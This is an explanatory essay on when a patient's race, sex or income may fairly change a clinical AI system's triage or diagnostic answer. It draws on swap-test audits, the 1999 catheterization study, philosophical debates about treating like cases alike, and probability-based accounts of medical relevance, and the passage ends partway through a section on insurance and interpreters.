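# When patient demographics may change a clinical AI system's answer, and when the change is unfair

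## Clinical AI systems and the patient details they receive

A clinical AI system is a computer program that uses facts about a patient to answer a medical question, such as how likely a heart attack is or how soon the patient should see a doctor. These facts usually include demographic attributes, such as age, sex, race, income, housing and language. Some attributes are relevant to some illnesses, but many have no bearing on the question being asked. One natural view is that the system's answer should change with an attribute only when the attribute is medically relevant, and that any other change is unfair to the patient.

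### Equations, classifiers and language models

Medicine used algorithms long before it used AI. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to any automated rule that supports a clinical decision, even one as simple as a starting age for mammography. A risk equation is more complex than a single cut-off because it combines several measurements into a probability. The European equation SCORE2, for example, estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers modelled men and women separately and divided Europe into four regions by average risk. A man and a woman with the same cholesterol and blood pressure can therefore receive different estimates, and anyone who reads the equation can work out how much of the difference comes from sex.

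An image classifier's workings are not visible in this way. Developers train it on many labelled pictures, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its labels match theirs. Google's Automated Retinal Disease Assessment, for example, examines scans of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can lead to blindness. It has no line labelled "sex" or "race", so someone has to test the program from outside to learn whether such an attribute affects its answers.

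The same goes for a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and writes replies. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, gives the public medical information and advice on how urgently to seek care. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), OpenAI reported about 40 million daily users within weeks. The tool accepts whatever people type, so a patient describing her cough may also mention her job and her landlord, whether or not they matter.

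### How an attribute gets in

The most direct way for a system to receive a patient's demographics is as a stated field. SCORE2 requires the patient's sex. A 2007 equation for predicting whether a vaginal birth after a caesarean would succeed used race and ethnicity until its developers removed them in 2021. A language model can receive the same kind of detail in a sentence, such as "I'm a 47-year-old Black man."

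A name or a pronoun can also indicate a patient's demographics without stating them outright. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of language models in emergency departments, took real hospital records with the names removed and added first names typical of each patient's sex and race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of pain treatment, stated race and sex in some versions of a case and gave only a name in others. Young and Matthews tested both because developers train language models to respond carefully where race comes up, so an explicit label may prompt caution that a name does not.

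A name is one example of a proxy, a variable that carries information about another. Less obvious proxies include a drug on the medication list, the wording of a complaint, and a dialect. A photograph of a rash also shows the patient's skin colour. Chakradeo and colleagues describe a program in the United States that chose patients for preventive care, using past healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Because Black patients had poorer access to care, their costs were lower than those of White patients with the same conditions, and the program rated them as healthier. This can happen even when race is not recorded in the data, so deleting the race field often fails to remove the information about race.

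### One patient, described twice

A vignette is a short written patient case. For example, it might describe a 47-year-old man who has felt pressure in his chest on the stairs for two weeks, which eases when he rests, and give his pulse, blood pressure and medicines. Medical schools have long taught with vignettes, and these frequently include the patient's race, ethnicity and gender, as Lee, Gilliland and colleagues (2022) note in *Race, ethnicity, and gender representation in clinical case vignettes*. A swap test gives the same system two copies of a vignette, identical except that one says "a 47-year-old man" and the other says "a 47-year-old Black man", and compares the answers.

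Answers are easiest to compare when they can be counted. In emergency medicine, the answer compared is usually the triage level, the urgency that staff assign to a patient on arrival. The main scale in American hospitals is the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (resuscitation) to 5 (non-urgent). Chest pain is generally rated 2 or 3, according to *Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores*, an analysis of 204,064 emergency patients. Level 2 is for high-risk conditions that need quick evaluation, and level 3 is for stable patients who will need several hospital resources. The man on the stairs is therefore near the boundary between the two, and a shift of one level could change how long he waits. In *Patient Demographic Factors in Emergency Department Triage Acuity and Care Timeliness*, a study of 5,788 people with chest pain, those at level 2 reached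 a clinician significantly sooner.

A single pair is weak evidence about a system, so auditors run hundreds or thousands and report the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the answer changes. If the triage level differs in 80 of 1,000 pairs, the flip rate is 8%. Published rates vary widely. When Young and Matthews swapped gender in their emergency cases, the rate ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%, depending on the model. The flip rate doesn't show the direction of the changes. It is 8% whether 40 triage levels move up and 40 move down or all 80 move down, though the second result would leave one group waiting longer. A flip also doesn't prove that the added word caused the change, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run.

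A tester must also choose which prompts to compare. The pair above compares a prompt that states the patient's race with one that doesn't. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) did the same in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, writing "Black" for half the patients and leaving the White patients' race unstated. One of their cases was new chest pain on exertion, for which the correct advice was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

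The trouble with this design is that omitting a detail does not give a neutral baseline. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports what three models advised for identical neurological symptoms at age 38, with thirty runs for each description. Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room in 33.3% of runs for a man, in none for a woman, and in 16.7% when the prompt left gender out, which is halfway between. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 93.3% of runs for a man, 73.3% for a woman and 100% with gender left out. With so few runs, the gap between 93.3% and 100% could be chance, but the result without gender was clearly not halfway between the other two. An auditor who wants to know whether Black and White patients get different answers should name both races, because leaving one out tests whether mentioning race changes the answer.

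Ramaswamy and colleagues also made ChatGPT Health pick one letter, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department), without letting it ask questions first. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that consumers do not use chatbots this way. They blame the exam format for the tool's under-triage of 51.6% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses, all to an asthma case or a diabetic one). Their objection is about accuracy, but it also applies to swap tests. Forcing the tool to pick a letter makes two answers easy to compare, but it rules out follow-up questions that might have closed or opened a gap between those answers in a real conversation.

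### Physicians and scripted chest pain

Researchers ran this kind of experiment on doctors long before chatbots existed. The best-known example is *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999). Hospital records had already shown that Black patients, and in some studies women, underwent fewer heart procedures. The records could not show why, because insurance, symptoms and patients' wishes might also have differed by race and sex.

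Schulman and colleagues filmed eight actors, one for each combination of race (Black or White), sex and age (55 or 70), in identical gowns, reading the same scripts with the same hand movements. Every patient was a current or retired assembly supervisor, and insurance varied only with age. The team also varied the patient's coronary risk (two levels), type of chest pain (three) and stress test result (three), which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 144 cases. At two national meetings, 720 primary care physicians each watched one case, five physicians to a case. They knew the study was about clinical decisions but not that it was about race and sex. Each physician estimated the probability of coronary disease, saw the stress test result, estimated again, and decided whether to refer the patient for cardiac catheterization, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart to examine it.

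The physicians referred 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women. They also referred 90.6% of the White patients and 84.7% of the Black patients.

The gap in referrals persisted among patients whom the physicians considered equally likely to have heart disease. A difference in the estimated likelihood of disease could have been a legitimate reason for the gap, but it doesn't explain it. The physicians did at first think disease less likely in the women, at 64.1% on average against 69.2% for the men. After the stress test, their estimates were nearly equal (86.1% and 87.5%), and the statistical analysis adjusted for each physician's own final estimate.

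The remaining difference could still have several causes. Schulman and colleagues thought subconscious stereotypes were more likely than open prejudice, but said their design could not determine the form of the bias. The physicians had volunteered at a conference, so they may not have been typical. Only two actors played each combination of race and sex, so one actor's manner could be mistaken for an effect of race. Including the physicians' ratings of each patient's personality did not change the main result, which is somewhat reassuring. Audits of language models have the same problem with names, which is why Young and Matthews used two names per group in their pain study.

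### What an odds ratio of 0.6 means

Schulman and colleagues expressed both gaps as an odds ratio of 0.6. The public heard that Black patients and women were 40% less likely to get the referral, as the Los Angeles Times recounted in *Study Overstated Racism, Heart Disease Link, Journal Says*. In July 1999, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch rebutted that claim in the journal that had published the study. Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999) explains their argument.

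The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). The odds of referral were 0.906/0.094, or about 9.6, for White patients and 0.847/0.153, or about 5.5, for Black patients. The odds ratio is therefore 5.5/9.6, or roughly 0.6, while the ratio of the probabilities is 0.847/0.906, or 0.93. Black patients were thus about 7% less likely to get a referral, which is the figure Penn LDI gives in *1999 NEJM Article on Physician Racial, Gender Bias Stirs Controversy*.

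The odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal when an event is rare. Had the referral rates been 1% and 0.6%, both ratios would have been about 0.6. They differ when nearly everyone gets the referral, because the odds then depend mostly on the small share who don't, 1 − *p*. The difference in that share is real: Black patients went without a referral 1.6 times as often as White patients (15.3% against 9.4%). A reader given the percentages can see that the referral rates are close and that the rates of going without one are proportionally further apart, but a reader given only "0.6" will probably see neither.

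Schwartz and colleagues also objected to the grouping. The referral rate was 91% for White men, White women and Black men, and 78% for Black women.

| Comparison | Referral rates | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White patients | 84.7% and 90.6% | 0.93 | 0.6 |
| Women and men | 84.7% and 90.6% | 0.93 | 0.6 |
| Black women and White men | 78% and 91% | 0.86 | 0.4 |

The result for Black women lowered the averages for both Black patients and women, which explains why the two numbers are the same. Schulman and colleagues reported the result for Black women separately, but still concluded that race and sex "independently influence" physicians. Their test of whether race and sex acted in combination gave *P* = 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so some doubt remains about whether the effect was confined to Black women.

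The correction made the gap smaller and changed where it appeared, but 13 percentage points is still a large difference between patients with the same script. *Do emergency medicine health care workers rate triage level of chest pain* (2024) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 1,563 emergency doctors and nurses read the same chest-pain case with a randomly chosen picture of the patient. They put 62% of the men and 49% of the women in the two most urgent of five triage classes. By race, the figures were 58% for White patients and 47% for Black patients. Results for patients of North African or southeast Asian appearance did not differ clearly from those for White patients.

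Schwartz and colleagues also objected that the study assumed referral was the right decision. Catheterization is invasive, and more medical care is not always better. A gap in referral rates shows that physicians treated matching patients differently, but not which patients got the better decision.

In *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses*, Kim, Cai and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT-4 and Bard 19 vignettes that earlier researchers had tested on clinicians, varying the patient's gender, race and social status. In one heart case, a chatbot called coronary disease likely in a White woman and unlikely in a Black woman. The models are long out of date, and Kim and colleagues kept only the first reply to each prompt, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Their choice of vignettes matters more, because the original researchers had written them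 so that gender, race and social status did not affect the standard of care, which meant that no difference in the answers could be medically justified.

### Which differences need a reason

Suppose a triage system assigns a 47-year-old man to level 3 when the note omits his race and to level 2 when the note says he is Black. The added word may carry real information about his heart, or the system may only be reproducing a habit in how people write about Black patients. Few people would ask for a justification if the two answers differed only in wording, but this difference affects how long he waits to be seen. Which differences between the answers need a reason, and what counts as one?

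## The argument that an answer should depend only on medically relevant facts

Suppose a triage system puts the man with chest pain at level 2 when the note calls him White and at level 3 when it calls him Black. Someone who thinks this unfair can defend the charge with an argument in five premises:

1. A decision-maker should treat like cases alike.
2. In medicine, two cases are alike when they match in every medically relevant fact.
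3. The attribute that differs between the two versions is not medically relevant to the question asked.
4. That attribute caused the answer to change.
5. A change without a medically relevant reason treats someone unfairly.

It follows that the system treated one of the two patients unfairly. A critic who disagrees must reject at least one premise.

Premises 1 and 2 set a standard for clinical decisions in general. The others each need a different kind of support. Premise 3 needs medical research on whether race matters to the urgency of this chest pain. Premise 4 needs experiments showing that the word "Black", rather than chance variation between runs, changed the answer. Premise 5 is a moral claim, and it doesn't follow from premises 1 and 2, because a decision-maker can break a good rule without wronging anybody.

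### What "treat like cases alike" leaves open

In *Politics* (translated as *A Treatise on Government*), Aristotle reports the common opinion that justice is a kind of equality and that equals should receive equal things, but he adds that someone still has to determine who is equal to whom. He gives the example of one person who plays the flute best and another who is better born and better looking. He argues that the best flute should go to the best player, even if birth and beauty are worth more than musical skill and the second person surpasses others in them by a wider margin, because birth and beauty have no bearing on playing the flute. If they did count, people would have to weigh any advantage against any other, such as bodily strength against wealth.

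According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle that people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated alike was the dominant view of equality from Plato and Aristotle until Rousseau's day. Philosophers call the principle formal because it doesn't specify which respect is relevant, and almost any could be chosen. Bernard Williams's 1962 essay "The Idea of Equality", reprinted in his collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), points out that a person could satisfy the principle while treating Black people differently just because they were Black. A triage program that lowered every Black patient's priority by one level would satisfy it in the same way.

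The law professor Peter Westen went further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), arguing that people should stop appealing to equality altogether. Steven Burton's reply, *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* (1982), sets out Westen's reasoning in steps. If "alike" meant alike in every respect, the principle would apply to nobody, and if it meant alike in at least one respect, everyone would have to receive the same treatment. "Alike" must therefore mean alike in a respect that matters morally, and knowing which respects matter requires a standard specifying who should receive what. But anyone who has such a standard can apply it to each person directly, so appealing to equality adds nothing.

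A hospital's standard might assign triage level 2 to chest pressure on exertion. A Black patient with this symptom who is placed at level 3 can complain that he belongs at level 2 without knowing how anyone else was triaged.

Comparing how people are treated can even make an injustice look fair. Jeremy Waldron's *The Substance of Equality* (1991), a review of Westen's later book, repeats an example from the philosopher William Frankena. A ruler who boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself acts unjustly, though he treats everyone the same. Similarly, a chatbot that told every patient with a heart attack to stay at home would have a flip rate of zero.

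### Replies to Westen

Westen's critics accept that the principle does not specify which facts are relevant, but deny that this makes it useless. Erwin Chemerinsky, in *In Defense of Equality* (1983), argues that Westen proved only that equality alone is insufficient, and that it is still the only concept by which we recognize that different treatment matters. Auditing fits this view, since an auditor who sees two matching patients get different triage levels looks for an explanation before knowing which level is right.

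Westen denied that there is a general presumption of equality, though, and Waldron describes a case where it looks weak. A parent finds the playroom wrecked. Three of the four children are clearly guilty, but the evidence about the fourth is mixed. A presumption of equality would mean punishing him with the others, while a presumption of innocence would mean letting him off. Similarly, an unexplained difference between a system's answers for two patients is a reason to investigate, but a poor basis for concluding that the difference is unfair.

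Burton objects that the standards Westen would use in place of equality also have to be applied by comparing cases. The American constitution protects freedom of speech, but its words don't settle whether a protester who hangs the governor in effigy is engaging in speech. A judge has to decide whether the act is more like criticizing the governor in public or more like an ordinary crime. If emptiness is a reason to discard equality, it is a reason to discard rules too, so Burton concludes that Westen's method proves too much. A triage nurse also compares cases when she decides whether two weeks of pressure on the stairs is risky enough for level 2. But she has to compare the right features, and Burton's reply doesn't identify them.

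Waldron grants that many disputes about equality are really disputes about which principle of distribution to use, but he argues that a deeper idea, equal concern for everyone's interests, helps people choose the principle. His example is Israel during the Iraqi missile attacks of 1991, when the government issued gas masks to citizens but not to people in the occupied territories, saying there were too few for everyone. It could instead have given priority to rescue workers, which would have improved the chances even of people without masks, or to the most vulnerable. In Waldron's illustration, people with a sealed room have a 10% chance of harm in an attack and people without one have a 50% chance, so giving masks to the second group brings the risks closer together.

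A government could appeal to everyone's interests to justify putting either rescue workers or the vulnerable first, but not to justify putting citizens first, because non-citizens gain nothing from that policy. Equal concern therefore excludes the citizens-first policy, though it does not decide between the other two. The same test applies to an emergency department. Patients who have to wait can accept that sicker people go first, because they would want the same if they were sicker. They have no comparable reason to accept a queue that depends on race or income.

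Westen's objection therefore defeats anyone who stops at premise 1, but premise 2 supplies a standard. A swap test makes that standard easier to apply because the two copies of a vignette differ in one stated attribute, so only that attribute's relevance is in dispute. With two real patients, someone would have to judge the relevance of many differences. Westen could still reply that premise 1 is now redundant, and that the argument might as well begin with the rule that clinical answers should depend only on medically relevant facts. The argument would lose little by starting there, but it would still need a reason for accepting the rule.

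### Ill health as the ground of medical care

Williams wrote that, leaving aside preventive medicine, "the proper ground of distribution of medical care is ill ...", and he considered this a necessary truth. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) divide his reasoning into three steps. First, the reasons for distributing a good in a particular way should reflect the reasons for providing it. Second, people provide health care because it makes the sick well. Third, health care should therefore go to the sick.

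Where treatment costs money, two people with the same illness can receive different care because one is rich and the other poor. Williams called this an irrational state of affairs. A defender may answer that money is only the means of getting care, not a reason for deserving it. Williams saw something in the distinction but thought it merely clarified his charge that illness ought to decide who gets care and in practice doesn't. He required that reasons be relevant and also that they actually determine who gets care. Swap tests are well suited to checking the second requirement. If a hospital's policy is to triage by clinical need alone, an audit that changes only the patient's income can reveal whether its software follows the policy.

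Williams also denied that relevance depends only on which moral principles a person holds. He argued that a ruler who executes everyone whose name contains three Rs is acting on an arbitrary whim, not an unusual moral principle. People who discriminate by colour seem to recognize this, because they rarely cite colour alone. They claim that it is linked to something that could be a reason, such as stupidity or insensitivity. A critic can then ask whether the link exists, which in medicine is a question for evidence.

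His claim doesn't cover everything that clinical AI systems do. He set aside preventive medicine, but the SCORE2 equation estimates the risk of future illness in people who may not be ill, so the reason for treating them has to be that risk. He was also writing about the distribution of care. His account fits triage well, because a triage level distributes clinicians' time. Basing a diagnosis only on relevant facts needs a different justification, since a diagnosis doesn't distribute anything.

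### Nozick's barber

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), took Williams to be relying on the general claim that if an activity's description includes a goal, only that goal can properly determine who benefits from the activity. Barbering also has such a goal, so by the same reasoning a barber would have to serve whoever most needs a haircut. Nozick saw no injustice in a barber choosing the customers he likes talking to, or serving only those who tip well because he is earning his tuition. He also didn't think a gardener must go to the lawn that most needs work, and he saw no reason why a doctor should be less free than either of them.

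Saying that healing is the essential goal of medicine doesn't show that everyone who does a doctor's work should allocate it by need. Nozick imagined "schmoctoring", which involves the same work but has the practitioner's income as its goal, and Williams had given no reason why schmoctors should allocate their services by need. In Nozick's view, this left Williams with only the claim that society should provide for its members' important needs, which he had not argued for. Williams had also ignored the fact that medical care consists of other people's work, and Nozick thought that those people may decide for themselves whom to give it to.

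Paul Russell, in *Nozick, Need and Charity* (1987), concedes that Nozick's barber example defeats Williams's version of the argument and offers a narrower one. People can need both haircuts and medical care, but only going without medical care causes them serious harm. Russell argues that need should decide who gets essential goods such as medical care, but doesn't have to decide who gets other goods. As for where these essential goods come from, he holds that people have a duty of charity, which limits what they are entitled to keep. A follower of Nozick would deny that the state may enforce that duty, so the disagreement about property remains.

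A triage program's users don't have to decide whether Nozick is right, because he was defending a provider's freedom to choose whom to serve and on what terms, whereas the program has to assess how urgent an illness is. A barber may turn away a customer with long hair, but if he tells the man that his hair is short, he is mistaken or lying, and his freedom to choose customers doesn't change that. A clinic might openly sell faster appointments, which Nozick's theory permits, but it would still be a mistake to record a patient's chest pain as more urgent because he is rich. A reader who agrees with Nozick that doctors may choose their patients can therefore still accept premise 2 as a claim about assessing illness.

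Andrew Ward objected to Williams on different grounds. In *Medical Care on a Balanced Diet* (1983), he recalls arguing that, on Williams's principles alone, the conclusion about wealth was correct but one-sided. The title of another of his papers, "The Penalties for Being Rich" (1978), suggests which side he thought Williams had neglected. Premise 2 rules out wealth as a reason to delay care as well as a reason to speed it up, so a program that moved rich patients down a level would break the rule as surely as one that moved poor patients down. An auditor who follows the premise has to count changes that favour disadvantaged patients along with those that harm them. Whether the two are equally unfair is a question about premise 5.

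### The physician's pledge

Physicians may have a reason to accept premise 2 even if Williams was wrong about the nature of medicine, because their profession has a pledge to that effect. In the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Geneva* (1948, last amended in 2017), physicians promise to make the patient's health and well-being their first consideration. They also promise not to let certain considerations "intervene between my duty and my patient", including age, disease or disability, ethnic origin, gender, nationality, race, social standing and "any other factor".

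The physician's pledge is a better answer to Nozick than an appeal to the goal of medicine. Unlike Nozick's barber, who remains free to pick his customers, a physician who freely takes the pledge gives up some of her freedom to choose whom she serves. Someone who values voluntary commitments therefore has good reason to hold her to it.

Nobody could follow the clause literally, however. It lists disease, which a doctor has to consider to treat a patient. It also lists age, although chest pain usually worries doctors more at 70 than at 17. "Any other factor" would even cover blood pressure. The sensible reading is that these facts may inform a doctor's judgement of what the patient needs but may not weaken her commitment to meeting that need. She must then be able to tell a relevant use of a fact from an irrelevant one. The pledge doesn't tell her how, which is the same gap that Westen found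 in the principle of equality.

The physician's pledge also binds only those who take it. Physicians who rely on a triage program in a hospital are still bound by it when they leave the decision to software. But someone using a chatbot at home may have no physician involved, and software companies don't take the pledge. For that person, the stronger reason to want answers based only on relevant facts is that other answers are likely to be wrong.

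### The argument from accuracy

That reason can be an argument on its own, one that doesn't depend on a theory of equality. Suppose a question has exactly one correct answer, *c*, and that race doesn't affect which answer is correct. If a system gives answer *a* for the White patient and a different answer *b* for the Black patient, *a* and *b* cannot both equal *c*, so at least one patient, and perhaps both, got a wrong answer. This applies to diagnoses as well as triage levels, so the argument covers the cases that Williams's account of distribution leaves out.

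The same reasoning gives a minimum error rate for any flip rate. Among *N* pairs with flip rate *f*, at least *fN* of the 2*N* answers are wrong, so the error rate is at least *f*/2. A flip rate of 8% in 1,000 pairs means at least 80 wrong answers out of 2,000, or 4%. An auditor can calculate this minimum without knowing the correct answers. When Young and Matthews swapped gender in emergency cases, the highest flip rate they found for a model was 43.8%. If every case had one correct triage level and gender never affected it, at least 21.9% of that model's answers would be wrong.

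Consistency is only a minimum requirement, because a system with a flip rate of zero can still be wrong every time, like the chatbot that sends everyone home. A flip also doesn't show which patient got the wrong answer. The argument applies equally to changes unrelated to race. If a model answered the same prompt differently on Monday and Tuesday, one of those answers would be wrong too. Accuracy therefore gives everyone a reason to object to flips, but no reason to think a flip caused by race is worse than one caused by chance.

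### When both answers are defensible

The argument from accuracy fails when a question has more than one acceptable answer. Two experienced nurses could reasonably disagree about whether the man on the stairs belongs at level 2 or level 3. If both levels are acceptable, a system that gives level 2 to the White version and level 3 to the Black version has made no error in either case. If it did the same with every borderline patient, a reviewer who examined each chart separately would approve them all, even though Black patients would wait longer.

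Numerical estimates raise a related difficulty. Suppose a program puts one patient's risk of a heart attack at 11% and the other's at 12%. Few doctors would trust any estimate to within one percentage point, so neither figure is clearly an error. Whether the two figures count as different depends on what doctors use them for. Waldron makes this point with two objects that weigh 15.71 and 16.01 ounces on a scientific balance but both weigh one pound on a grocer's scale. If doctors prescribe a drug to everyone above 10%, both patients get it and the gap is harmless, but if the threshold is 11.5%, only the patient at 12% gets it.

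In such cases, only an argument from consistency remains. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt used one against Westen in 1983, with an example that Hellman (2014) retells in *Equality Under the Law*. Identical twins with identical backgrounds are equally to blame for a burglary, and it is unclear whether probation or prison is the right punishment. The first twin gets probation. The judge who sentences the second believes that both deserve prison. Greenawalt argues that this judge still has a reason to choose probation, because the other twin got it. That reason doesn't come from any standard of correct punishment, so equality itself supplies a reason, which Westen had said it could not do. Christopher Peters, in *Equality Revisited*, also finds a non-circular version of the principle, in which one person's treatment is a reason to treat another person the same way.

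Consistency can also preserve mistakes. Peters's *Foolish Consistency* (1996) opens with a passage in which Thomas Hobbes denies that a judge who has made an error must repeat it in the next similar case. Likewise, if a program wrongly sends home one patient with a heart attack, it shouldn't send the next one home for the sake of consistency. Hobbes's objection doesn't apply when levels 2 and 3 are both acceptable, because giving the second patient the same level as the first repeats no error. Consistency is therefore most persuasive in the borderline cases that the argument from accuracy doesn't cover.

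Premise 1 still doesn't single out race. Suppose a program tossed a coin for every borderline patient. Matching patients would often get different levels, which premise 1 forbids, but each would have had the same chance of being seen sooner. As Waldron recounts, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a parent with one dose of medicine should not toss a coin between a dying child and one who is merely uncomfortable, but those children have different needs. Between two patients with the same need, a coin toss seems fair enough, and certainly fairer than a rule that always sends the White patient in first. Premise 1 can't explain why, since both practices treat like cases differently. The explanation has to come from premises 4 and 5, which address what caused the difference and what is wrong with that cause. That explanation also depends on premise 3, because if being Black did change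 how urgently a man with these symptoms needed care, the two versions of him would not be like cases.

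## What makes a demographic fact medically relevant

Premise 3 of the argument is that race has no bearing on how urgently the man's chest pain needs attention. This claim covers only one attribute and one question, because the same attribute can be decisive for one question and useless for another. A patient's sex matters a great deal when a doctor is considering whether pregnancy is causing abdominal pain, but not at all when the doctor is setting a broken finger. Relevance also depends on what the doctor already knows: after a reliable negative pregnancy test, the doctor no longer needs the patient's sex to rule out pregnancy.

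### Probabilities and treatment thresholds

Probability theory can make this exact. Let *Y* be the condition in question, such as a heart attack, *X* everything already known about the patient, and *A* a demographic attribute. Then *A* is irrelevant to *Y* given *X* when

*P*(*Y* | *X*, *A*) = *P*(*Y* | *X*).

The left side is the probability of a heart attack given the findings and the attribute, and the right side is the probability given the findings alone. If the two are equal, the attribute adds no information about the chance of a heart attack beyond what the findings provide.

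A demographic attribute can be medically relevant without causing disease. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (Manski, 2021) treats race as an observable fact that may help to predict illness. Some critics demand proof of a causal link before doctors use race. Manski replies that a risk assessment aims only to predict illness as well as possible from what doctors can readily observe. He adds that race might become irrelevant if doctors knew patients' DNA and environments.

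*Y* has to be the patient's condition, though, not what the health system did about it. In the American program that used past costs as a proxy for illness, race was informative about spending, but the program was meant to identify illness.

Even a real shift in probability may not change the decision. Heart attack risks of 11% and 12%, for example, lead to different treatment only if the doctor's threshold for treating lies between them. That threshold depends on how much the treatment helps people who are sick and harms people who are healthy.

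Suppose a disease affects 10% of one group and 2% of another, among patients with the same symptoms. A positive test result is ten times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 10. To update the probability of disease after a positive result, a doctor converts it to odds and multiplies by the likelihood ratio. In the first group, a positive result raises the odds from 1/9 to 10/9, a probability of 10/19, or 53%. In the second, it raises them from 1/49 to 10/49, a probability of 10/59, or 17%. With a much stronger test, whose likelihood ratio is 1,000, the probabilities are 99% and 95%.

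| Evidence | First group | Second group | Thresholds at which the group changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms only | 10% | 2% | Between 2% and 10% |
| Positive test, likelihood ratio 10 | 53% | 17% | Between 17% and 53% |
| Positive test, likelihood ratio 1,000 | 99% | 95% | Between 95% and 99% |

After the weaker test, a doctor who treats at 30% should treat the first patient and not the second. A doctor who treats at 10% should treat both, and one who waits for 60% should treat neither. After the stronger test, the group no longer matters for nearly any decision, except whether to give a treatment so dangerous that doctors want to be more than 95% sure. By the strict equation, the group is always relevant here, because the first patient's odds stay 5.4 times the second's however strong the test is (assuming the test works equally well in both groups).

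Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, derive a screening threshold from the costs and benefits of screening. They set the cost of screening one person at 1 and the benefit of detecting diabetes at *r*. Screening a person whose probability of diabetes is *p* then has an expected net benefit of *pr* − 1, which is positive when *p* is above 1/*r*. They set *r* at 70, which puts the threshold at about 1.4%, close to the 1.5% that current guidelines imply.

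Researchers predicted diabetes in about 18,000 Americans from age and body mass index. Among Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes, and the errors persisted when the model also used family history, income, insurance and several other facts. Race and ethnicity were therefore relevant to the probability. Yet including them left the screening recommendation unchanged for 84% of Asian, 93% of White, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black patients.

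The patients whose recommendations changed were close to the threshold, where the benefit of screening roughly equals its cost. Someone with a true risk of 2% who misses screening loses 0.02 × 70 − 1 = 0.4 times the cost of a screening, or $40 if a screening costs $100. Averaged over everyone, the more accurate model was worth about $1.50 per person.

Coots and colleagues warn that this may not hold under scarcity. If a tight budget limited screening to the half of Americans at highest risk, people near the cut-off would gain a lot from being screened, and the more accurate model's benefit to racial minorities would be about ten times as large. The warning applies to triage because emergency departments ration clinicians' time, so a small but real difference in risk could matter more in a crowded emergency department than in a screening clinic.

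A demographic fact is medically relevant if it changes the best answer to a question, given everything else known. Any real shift in a probability changes the best answer when the answer is the probability itself, but when the answer is a decision, the shift must cross a threshold to change it.

### Four ways an attribute can matter

The clearest cases involve anatomy. A 25-year-old woman with sudden pain low in the abdomen may have a pregnancy growing outside the uterus, which can kill her. Being male usually rules this out. The relevant fact is whether the patient could be pregnant, and sex is a proxy for it. The proxy fails for a woman who has had her uterus removed and for a transgender man who still has one. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a study of language models, defines sex as binary and acknowledges that this leaves out intersex variation and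 later changes to a patient's recorded sex.

Patients can also respond differently to the same drug. Carbamazepine, a medicine for epilepsy and nerve pain, can cause a life-threatening skin reaction in people with a gene variant called HLA-B\*15:02. The variant is fairly common among people of Han Chinese, Thai and Malay ancestry and rare among people of European or Japanese ancestry. The US Food and Drug Administration advises doctors to test for the variant before prescribing the drug to patients whose ancestry makes them more likely to carry it. Ancestry helps doctors decide whether to order the test, but it adds little about the danger from this variant once they have the result. The label "Asian" is too coarse for this decision because it covers both Thai and Japanese patients.

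A disease may be more common in one group. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, affects about 1 in 365 Black babies born in the United States and 1 in 16,300 Hispanic babies. A doctor who sees a child with unexplained anaemia and attacks of pain has reason to consider the disease sooner if the child is Black. But American hospitals screen all newborns for it, because screening is cheap and early treatment prevents deaths. The threshold for testing is so low that a forty-fold difference in frequency doesn't affect who gets the test.

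Circumstances are the least biological of the four. Homelessness matters to a discharge plan because a patient without a refrigerator can't easily store insulin, and one without an address may never receive a letter about a follow-up appointment. Homelessness doesn't by itself make chest pain more or less urgent, but it can be evidence about something that affects urgency. If a patient arrives confused on a January night, a nurse who knows he sleeps outdoors should consider hypothermia, at least until someone takes his temperature.

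However, the evidence has to support the specific inference drawn from a demographic fact. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) includes test questions for medical language models based on known stereotypes, including the stereotype that homeless patients deliberately fail to take their medicines. Homelessness is relevant to discharge, but a model that planned treatment on that assumption would be using it for the wrong reason.

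### Insurance, interpreters and other hard cases

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models triaged children, adding one detail at a time to each case. The prompt told the models to ignore "invalid determinants" of urgency, including race, insurance, housing, need for an interpreter, psychiatric history, earlier hospital stays and concerns about safety at home, unless one "directly changes clinical urgency explicitly stated in the vignette".

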